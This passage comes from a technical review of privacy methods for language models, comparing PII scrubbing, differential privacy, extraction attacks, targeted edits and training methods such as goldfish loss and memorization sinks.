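After scrubbing, the attacker's 1% success rate is no better than picking one of the 100 candidates at random. Some leaks may still go undetected, because Lukas and colleagues used the same taggers to scrub the data and to recognize PII afterwards. A name that the taggers miss stays in the training data and goes uncounted when the model writes it. Lukas and colleagues used the same taggers for both jobs because large hand-labelled data sets were scarce, and they describe their leakage figures as a lower bound.

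Scrubbing could miss a large share of the PII. Lukas and colleagues cite recall of 84–93% for a recognizer fine-tuned on hand-labelled PII, and 77% for one without that training. If a fifth of the PII survived scrubbing and leaked at the ordinary model's rate of 23%, an attacker could extract nearly 5% of all the PII, compared with 3% under differential privacy. The true rate might well be lower, because scrubbing also reduces the number of copies. Still, the zeros in the table aren't enough to conclude that scrubbing protects PII better than differential privacy does.

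The AUC of 0.82 shows that the scrubbed model still responds differently to its training sentences than to new ones. Removing the names did not stop it from learning the text around them. Differential privacy reduced the AUC to chance, but it only limits the influence of each record, so a model can still learn a phone number that appears in 20 people's emails. Lukas and colleagues found that ordinary models sometimes leaked PII that appeared only once in the training data, but they never saw models trained with differential privacy do so.

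Scrubbing raised perplexity from 9 to 16, but most of the increase seems to come from the model no longer predicting names and numbers, which is the purpose of redaction. When Lukas and colleagues masked the PII that the ordinary model generated, its perplexity also rose, to 14. The remaining 2 points are a better estimate of how much scrubbing harmed the model.

### Personal details in medical and legal conversations

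Furukawa and Oprea studied a situation closer to current practice, in which a company fine-tunes a chatbot on its own customers' conversations. They started with medical and legal questions from Reddit and assigned each one to an invented person of matching age, sex and background. Llama-3.3-70B then extended the conversations with tasks that require personal details, such as drafting an email to a doctor or a court filing. Each person appears in two or three conversations on average. Because the details are invented, the model can't have learned them before fine-tuning.

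The attacker knows a person's name and can see the probabilities the model gives to each next token. Ordinary beam search can discard the right answer too early. "12/1" may be a more likely start to a date than "12/3", for example, even if "12/31" is more likely than "12/11" once the date is complete. Furukawa and Oprea's attack, COVA, therefore keeps several hundred partial answers before it starts to discard any. For dates of birth and cities, it then ranks the best complete answers *C* by

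log P(*C* | prompt about this person) − log P(*C* | general prompt)

The prompts might be "The date of birth of Todd Vasquez is" and "The date of birth is". Subtracting the second term lowers the score of answers that the model tends to give for everyone, such as large cities.

The table shows the share of details that were among the attacker's best 50 guesses, before and after Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the medical conversations.

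| What the attacker has | City | Email address | Date of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name only | 11.1% → 15.7% | 7.9% → 15.9% | 0% → 0.2% |
| The name and the training text with PII removed | 8.0% → 22.6% | 9.0% → 20.8% | 0% → 2.6% |

Much of the attacker's success when given only a name is guesswork, since the original model already found 11% of the cities. But fine-tuning roughly doubled the share of email addresses found. It also raised that share from 5.5% to 13.2% in a similar test on a closed model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, through its public interface.

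The result in the second row means that a hospital gives attackers better prompts if it trains a model on its original records and then publishes a redacted copy. To protect patients, it has to redact the records before training.

Furukawa and Oprea report leakage only for models trained on unredacted text, so their study doesn't show how much Presidio reduces it. The reduction probably depends on the type of detail, because Presidio's recall varies by type. Presidio caught every email address, so a model trained on the redacted text should leak those no more often than the original model can guess them. Its recall for locations was 62%, so if misses are independent, a city mentioned three times would survive redaction at least once 76% of the time.

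### When a model needs personal details

Redaction hardly changed the usual quality scores in this study, but it hurt the tasks in which a user supplies personal details and expects the model to use them:

| | Medical: original | Medical: redacted | Legal: original | Legal: redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2.37 | 2.47 | 2.25 | 2.37 |
| BLEU (0–100) | 25.3 | 24.9 | 27.9 | 25.9 |
| Similarity of meaning (up to 1) | 0.720 | 0.716 | 0.746 | 0.735 |
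| Answers without placeholders | 100% | 64.3% | 100% | 84.8% |

Perplexity rose by only 4–5%, but when a task needed personal details, the medical model left a placeholder in more than a third of its answers. A patient who asks it to tidy up an email to the doctor might get back a message signed PERSON. The model also often used the wrong tag, for example replacing a clinic's name with PERSON or DATE_TIME.

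The last row counts an answer as a success if it contains no placeholder, even if the answer gives the wrong phone number or leaves it out. The original text has no placeholders, so a model trained on it is unlikely to write one, and its 100% doesn't mean that it handled every task correctly.

The failure may also come more from the tags than from redaction itself. A model trained on tagged answers learns to end emails with PERSON. With plausible false values instead of tags, it would learn to end emails with a name, ideally the one the user gave in the request. This would require developers to use the same false name in the request and the answer, but they could choose a new one for each conversation to make it harder to link conversations. Furukawa and Oprea tested only tags, so we don't know how much of the loss false values would prevent.

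### Effects on other people's details

Removing some people's personally identifiable information (PII) from the training data can lead a model to memorize other people's PII, as Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*. They also found that adding PII can make other people's PII easier to extract.

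Redacting one person's details could expose another's. Suppose the training data contains Marta Voss's phone number 20 times and Marta Vale's twice. Given "Ring Marta", the model produces Voss's number. If Voss has her details removed and the developers retrain the model, the most likely continuation may now be Vale's number. The model would still leak one number, but the redaction would have harmed Vale.

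Redacting some people's data can change what a model reveals about others. Testers should therefore try to extract the details not only of people who asked for removal but also of those still in the data, especially those with similar names or addresses. This effect is a reason to redact a whole category, such as all phone numbers, rather than remove individuals one request at a time. It also complicates comparisons with targeted edits, which can also change what the model reveals about people who didn't ask for removal.

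### Masking random spans

Studies of redaction rarely include a control that masks random spans, the equivalent of random ablation. For each span the detector finds, researchers would leave that span in place and mask a harmless one of the same length in the same kind of document. If Marta's number appears 20 times, they would choose a phrase that also appears 20 times and mask every copy. The training data would then lose as much text and contain as many masks as with real redaction, so any difference in leakage would come from which text was masked.

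The detector should hide PII much more reliably than random masks, which would hide Marta's number only about one time in 20 if they covered 5% of the text. The difference for verbatim copying is much harder to predict. A passage with a two-token gap is difficult to reproduce exactly whether the gap hides a phone number or two ordinary words, although the model might fill in the ordinary words correctly. Attributing a drop in *k*-extractable sequences after redaction to the detector therefore requires a comparison with random masks.

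The masks also have to cover the same tokens in every copy of a passage. If they hid a different 10% of the tokens in each of 20 copies, each token would still be visible in about 18 of them, and the model could learn the whole passage.

*Class Machine Unlearning for Complex Data via Concept Inference and Data Poisoning* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this comparison. The researchers took models that had learned about the invented authors in TOFU and fine-tuned them on answers with some of the words masked. They chose the words by integrated gradients, at random, with an entity recognizer, or by asking the model itself what to redact. They stopped each run at the first checkpoint they tested that almost never named the two forgotten authors. The table shows how closely the models' answers about other authors still matched the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1.

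| | Integrated gradients | Random words | Entity recognizer | Model's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.808 | 0.803 | 0.789 | 0.812 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.542 | 0.541 | 0.538 | 0.542 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.527 | 0.533 | 0.546 | 0.545 |

Masking random words worked about as well as masking carefully chosen ones. But every version also masked the author's name, and the test of forgetting was whether the model wrote that name, so the other masked words could hardly affect the result. The versions also masked many of the same words. Integrated gradients and random choice each masked roughly a quarter of the words, so about a quarter of their choices would match by chance, but 71–77% did, probably in large part because both masked the names.

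A better test would leave the names in place in one set of runs and check whether the model still knows the facts about each author. Even this test would only approximate the missing control, because it fine-tunes a model that has already learned the text.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

The closest relative of random-span masking in ordinary training is the goldfish loss, which Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* The model reads the full text, but the training loss skips a fixed share of the tokens, such as one in four. For a text of tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, training minimizes

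−(1/*N*) Σₜ gₜ log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁)

where gₜ is 0 for the skipped tokens and 1 for the rest, and *N* is the number of tokens that count. The model never gets direct practice at predicting the skipped tokens. When it later tries to recite the passage, it has to guess each of them from its general knowledge of language, and a wrong guess can throw off everything that follows.

Suppose a 48-token passage has 12 skipped tokens, and the model guesses each one correctly 70% of the time. Its chance of reproducing the whole passage is then 0.7¹², or about 1.4%. The method decides whether to skip each token by applying a fixed scrambling function to the few tokens before it. The choice looks random but is the same in every copy of the passage, even across documents. A small change to the wording can alter the choice for the next few tokens, so near copies may train the model on some of the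 tokens skipped in the original.

Swiss universities have used the goldfish loss beyond small experiments, in pretraining Apertus, a family of open language models released in 2025.

The goldfish loss protects long passages much better than short personal details. If it skips one token in four at random, a two-token phone number has a 56% chance of keeping both tokens. Unlike random-span masking, it also leaves the skipped words visible as context for later ones. A study of the goldfish loss therefore can't fully replace the missing control, though it shows that disrupting the training signal without a detector can reduce verbatim copying.

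Developers could also combine the two ideas by running a detector and leaving only the sensitive tokens out of the loss. The model would still process emails containing names and phone numbers, but it would not be trained directly to produce those particular names and numbers, and the data would need no placeholders. Fine-tuning for chatbots already does something similar, because the loss usually covers only the assistant's answers. Furukawa and Oprea therefore made sure that personal details appeared in those answers, since details that appear only in a user's message influence the model less directly. It is still unknown whether skipping the sensitive tokens would reduce leakage as much as masking them, because the model could learn some of the details from their effect on the words that follow.

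## Comparing edits with redaction on equal terms

Targeted edits and redaction are hard to test on the same task because an edit requires a finished model and a known leak, while redaction requires a training run and a category of text to look for.

A test on known leaks is therefore unfair to redaction, because it ignores undiscovered leaks that redaction may prevent. It can also be unfair to the edit, because a redacted model may stop leaking an item just because it was retrained. The known leaks are the ones a particular model reproduced, and a second model trained on similar data would miss some of them by chance. In *Privacy Ripple Effects*, Borkar and colleagues took four email addresses that a model began to leak only some time after training on them. When they repeated the training between those two points with fresh text, the addresses leaked in only 36% of the repeats.

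No published study seems to test a targeted edit and the redaction of sensitive spans on the same memorized text. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) make the nearest comparison in *Memorization Sinks*. They trained a small model on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 others repeated 128 times each. They compared removing neurons from the finished model with training a new one without the repeated stories. But leaving out a whole story removes much more text than masking a phone number, and they measured loss instead of testing what the model would reproduce.

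### The arms of the experiment

A full comparison needs seven versions of the model:

| Version | How to make it |
|---|---|
| Original | Train on the full text |
| Redacted | Train on the same text with the sensitive spans masked |
| Randomly masked | Train on the same text with as many harmless spans masked |
| Edited | Apply the targeted edit to the original |
| Random ablation, equal number | Ablate as many random components of the original as the edit changes |
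| Random ablation, equal damage | Ablate random components of the original until it is as damaged as the edited model |
| Edited without the memory | Apply the same edit to a model that never saw the text |

Each pair answers a different question:

| Pair | Question |
|---|---|
| Original and randomly masked | How much memorization disappears through retraining and gaps in the text alone? |
| Redacted and randomly masked | Does it matter which text the detector masks? |
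| Edited and original | How much does the edit suppress? |
| Edited and random ablation of equal number | Does the choice of components matter? |
| Edited and random ablation of equal damage | Does the edit suppress more than general damage would? |
| Edited and edited without the memory | How much of the edit's effect has nothing to do with memorization? |
| Edited and redacted | Which leaves less memorized text for the same damage? |

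For the last version in the list of seven, the editing method has to choose its components again in the model that never saw the text, because neurons in two separately trained models don't correspond. If the two models are twins whose training data differed only in the passage, researchers can copy the exact weight change instead. If the edit raised the loss on Marta's line by 3 in the original and by 2.5 in the twin, most of the effect would be a general decline in the ability to predict such lines.

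Researchers should start the training runs from the same weights, use the same number of tokens, and repeat each run several times with different random seeds. These repeats are practical if researchers continue training an existing model, as *LACUNA* does. Its training mixture has 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, 1.4 billion about synthetic people and 2 billion of questions and answers, whereas full training runs often use hundreds of billions.

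The test items should read like ordinary text, because an experiment on random strings would overstate how well the edit works. Ghosal and colleagues also planted random strings of tokens, and one localization method, integrated gradients, removed them very effectively but worked poorly on the repeated stories. They argue that a model memorizes natural text partly with the same components it uses for language in general.

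### Plotting memorization against damage

Most methods have a setting that makes them stronger. An edit can change more neurons, and a detector can mask text it is less sure about. Researchers can run each method at several settings and plot the results as a curve, with damage on the horizontal axis and the share of items the model still reproduces on the vertical axis. At any given level of damage, the method with the lower curve is better.

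Redaction may have only one point on the plot, because each setting requires a new training run. One point is enough for a comparison if the edit's curve covers the same level of damage.

The following numbers are invented. A company knows of 200 phone numbers that its model leaks, and tests four remedies:

| | Rise in perplexity | Known numbers still leaking, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak edit | 1% | 90 |
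| Medium edit | 3% | 50 |
| Strong edit | 12% | 10 |
| Redaction | 3% | 20 |
| Random masking | 3% | 150 |
| Random ablation, same number as the strong edit | 0.5% | 196 |
| Random ablation, same damage as the strong edit | 12% | 70 |

The strong edit leaves 10 leaks and redaction leaves 20, but the edit does four times as much damage. When both methods do 3% damage, the edit leaves 50 leaks and redaction leaves 20, so redaction performs better.

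At 12% damage, random ablation leaves 70 leaks and the targeted edit leaves 10, so localization helps. Random masking stops 50 leaks even though every phone number is still in the data, so only 130 of the 180 leaks that redaction appears to prevent depend on masking the right text.

A different measure of damage could reverse the ranking again. Redacted models sometimes write placeholders where a user wants a name or number, which barely affects perplexity. If the horizontal axis showed how often models made this mistake, redaction might move far to the right while the edit stayed where it was. Researchers should draw a separate plot for each kind of damage that matters to users.

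### Known and unseen items

To measure performance on unseen items, one team can extract as many phone numbers as possible from the original model and give the editing team a random fifth of them. The editing team doesn't see the rest until it has finished. The split should be random because the leaks found first are probably the easiest to extract.

Suppose the original model leaks 1,000 numbers, of which the editing team knows 200. The medium edit leaves 50 of the known numbers. If it also suppresses a tenth of the other 800, 720 of those remain, for a total of 770 leaks. Redaction treats both groups alike, so if it leaves 10% of the numbers, 100 leaks remain. Even an edit that suppressed every known number would leave those 720.

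Whether suppressing an unseen item counts as success depends on the purpose. Ashuach and colleagues treated it as damage when their edit also made the model forget a third of the other email addresses. A company that wants to protect everyone's address would welcome the same result. Researchers have to decide beforehand which items the model should keep, because otherwise they can count the same effect as a harm for one method and a benefit for another.

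Researchers should also test numbers that the original model saw but did not leak, since a new training run may cause some of them to leak. Borkar and colleagues found 177 email addresses that became extractable only after later training on other text. When they removed the later text that overlapped with the names in those addresses and trained again, only 10 of the 177 became extractable. Any version trained on different data may therefore have new leaks. Comparing the redacted model with the randomly masked one would show whether redaction causes more new leaks than other changes to the text.

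### What each method costs

| | Edits | Redacted retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the text | Extract each item from the model | Run a detector over the whole corpus and check samples by hand |
| Changing the model | Localize the item, search for good settings and edit | Train a new model |
| Handling another request | Edit and test again | Nothing, if the detector already masked the item |
| Evaluation | After every edit or batch of edits | Once for each new model |

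Replacing a finished model is slow as well as expensive. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies for AI, notes that training a large language model may take months. But if a company redacts its data before a training run it has already planned, the extra cost is mainly that of finding what to redact.

Partitioning the data can reduce the compute needed for retraining. A developer splits the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, which takes a twentieth of the compute of full retraining. But each model is trained on much less text, and users have to wait for all 20 to run. Partitioning also saves no compute if Marta's number appears in all 20 parts, because every model must then be retrained.

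### When retraining becomes cheaper than editing

Let *D* be the cost of detection, *T* the cost of training, *V* the cost of testing the new model, and *c* the cost of one edit with its tests. One redacted retraining becomes cheaper than *n* separate edits when *n* exceeds

*n\** = (*D* + *T* + *V*)/*c*

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes about 1.26 × 10²² operations, using the common estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens. A processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 8,750 hours. Suppose detection takes another 200 GPU-hours (hours of work on one such processor), testing takes 50, and each edit takes 5, including the search for good settings. Redaction then takes 9,000 GPU-hours in total, so the break-even point is 9,000/5, or 1,800 requests.

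This number depends heavily on the circumstances:

- If the company is going to train a new model anyway, redaction adds only 250 GPU-hours, and the break-even point falls to 50 requests.
- If the detector misses 10% of the items that people later ask the company to remove, those still need edits, and the break-even point rises to 2,000.
- If one edit can handle 50 requests at once for the same 5 hours, the break-even point rises to 90,000.

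Suppressing passages in batches is realistic. BalancedSubnet took minutes to suppress several hundred together, though the search for its settings would have taken hours. If computing costs were the only consideration, a company with a finished model would rarely have a reason to retrain it.

The damage from repeated edits changes this. Let *H*(*n*) be the cost of the damage after *n* edits. The break-even point is now the *n* at which

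*cn* + *H*(*n*) = *D* + *T* + *V*

Any damage done by redaction belongs on the right-hand side, and would raise the break-even point.

To use this equation, we need to express damage in GPU-hours. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, provide a way to do so. They trained models of four sizes and fitted a curve of the form ℓ = α*C*^(−β), where ℓ is the loss and *C* is the training compute. The curve shows how much compute an undamaged model would need to reach the damaged model's loss. If an edit raises the loss from ℓ₀ to ℓ, the share of training compute it wastes is

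1 − (ℓ₀/ℓ)^(1/β)

This table applies the formula to the average perplexity that Hakimi and colleagues measured as they added REVS edits to OLMo-7B. The calculation uses an assumed β of 0.1 and the invented costs above.

| Requests | Perplexity | Training compute wasted | Cost of damage (GPU-hours) | Cost of edits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.59 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 17.18 | 12% | 1,020 | 125 | 1,140 |
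| 50 | 17.57 | 18% | 1,600 | 250 | 1,850 |
| 100 | 18.69 | 34% | 2,980 | 500 | 3,480 |

After 100 requests, the damage is equivalent to losing six times as much compute as the edits themselves use. If the combined total kept growing by about 35 GPU-hours per request, the break-even point would be about 260 requests instead of 1,800. With β at 0.2, it would be about 420. With OVE-MA, at up to five updates per request, the break-even point comes before the 100th request in two of the three orders that Hakimi and colleagues tried, because the edits in those two orders wasted at least 98% of the training compute.

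These figures are rough because they rest on 100 requests to one model and value lost quality at the cost of restoring it with more training. But damage outweighs computing costs so heavily that cheaper edits would hardly move the break-even point, while less damaging ones would move it a lot. Until less damaging edits are available, a sensible policy is to edit the current model when a leak is found and add that kind of text to the detector before the next scheduled training run, so that the edits have to last only until the new model is ready.

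### Training memorization into removable parts

Some researchers try to avoid both retraining and repeated edits by training the model in a way that makes memorized text easier to remove later. The model learns from the sensitive text, but training steers what it memorizes into components that developers can switch off.

An early version is example-tied dropout, which Maini, Mozer and colleagues tested on image classifiers in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023). During training, some neurons are active for every image, and each image also has its own small set of extra neurons, active only for that image. After training, the researchers switch off all the extra neurons.

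The researchers gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, which a model can learn only by memorizing them. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the classifier reproduced 99.3% of the wrong labels before they switched off the extra neurons and 3.1% afterwards. Its accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Its accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, mostly because it no longer classified unusual or ambiguous pictures correctly. Networks with ordinary dropout or fewer connections still learned over 99% of the wrong labels, so having fewer active neurons doesn't explain the result.

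In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) control which parts of a language model learn from which text. They add neurons, limit how much the original ones can learn from selected tokens, and delete the added neurons after training. A little further training on ordinary text then repairs some of the damage.

They tested this on children's stories, trying to remove what a 28-million-parameter model had learned from stories about forests and trees. When they labelled only some of those stories, gradient routing removed more than filtering out the labelled ones did. They attribute this to absorption: once the extra neurons have learned something from labelled text, the model also uses them on similar unlabelled text, so it is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere in the network.

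However, the model also became worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the share of text routed. The repair step mattered in a larger test, where Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology in a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting the chosen neurons raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 increase on biology papers related to weapons risks. After repair, and retraining on two of the papers, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the papers but only 0.03 above it on web text.

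### Memorization Sinks

Ghosal and colleagues tried a strict form of gradient routing in which training on repeated stories updated only the memorization neurons, and training on other stories updated only the general neurons. The model performed worse even before they removed any neurons, because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Removing the memorization neurons reduced its performance further, because the general neurons had come to depend on them.

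The alternative, Memorization Sinks, lets every story change the general neurons, which make up 70% of each MLP layer. The other 30% are "sinks". Each story has an identifier that switches on the same subset of sinks whenever the story is repeated. Other stories seldom overwrite what those sinks have learned, so the story's wording builds up there. The general neurons keep what many stories have in common.

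With the sinks removed, the small model did about as well on new stories as an ordinary model, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from almost zero to about two-thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated text and on new text. This is a large reduction in memorization, but Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could still extract the stories.

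The method also depends on recognizing repeated text. It still worked when 10% of the repeats had a wrong identifier, but much less well at 50%. This could be a serious problem for personal details. If Marta's number appears in 20 different emails, each email has its own identifier, so the general neurons would probably learn the number as something many documents share.

### Selective gradient masking with imperfect labels

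Shilov and colleagues developed a gentler form of gradient routing, called selective gradient masking. They tested it by removing knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia:

1. They reserve a small part of the model, consisting of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer.
2. Articles labelled as biology use the whole model but change only the reserved part.
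3. For a random tenth of the other articles, they switch the reserved part off, so the model learns to work without it.
4. The remaining articles train the whole model as usual.
5. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

Training on most of the text can still change every weight, which may be why this version does less harm than the strict one Ghosal and colleagues tried.

The labels come from Wikipedia's classifier and are imperfect, since an article about medicine may contain plenty of biology. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter that removes only biology articles and a strict one that also removes medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A higher figure means worse performance on that subject, which is the goal for biology but a drawback for everything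 else.

| | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Shilov and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, so the models trained with either filter saw more text on other subjects and improved in general knowledge. Because the final models therefore differed in general knowledge, the researchers compared loss on biology at points in training where the models had equal loss on other subjects. Selective gradient masking still removed more biology than either filter. This test is demanding because it compares the masked model with earlier versions of the filtered models, which had also learned less biology.

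Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on biology to see how quickly the knowledge would return. A model that had learned biology and then had it suppressed by RMU, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal representations, recovered in 50 steps. Recovery took 325 steps with the weak filter and 350 with either the strict filter or selective gradient masking. The small gap between masking and the weak filter overstates masking's advantage, because the two recovered similarly in the later stages when the weakly filtered model started with about the same general loss.

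Another experiment tested how well the method works when some of the text to be removed is unlabelled. The researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. The model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after the researchers removed the reserved part, it predicted Spanish only about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. Filtering would have left the full effect of those 144 million tokens. With perfect labels, however, filtering removes Spanish just as well and does less harm to English.

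These experiments test capabilities, such as knowing biology or Spanish, not verbatim text. An unlabelled Spanish story shares its vocabulary and grammar with the labelled ones, so the model can reuse what the reserved part has learned. A phone number that the detector misses everywhere shares little with other phone numbers except its format, so the model may well learn its digits outside the reserved part. The method is more likely to work if the detector misses only some copies of a number. Researchers could test both cases by hiding the labels for every copy of some numbers and for half the copies of others, then trying to extract the numbers after removing the reserved part.
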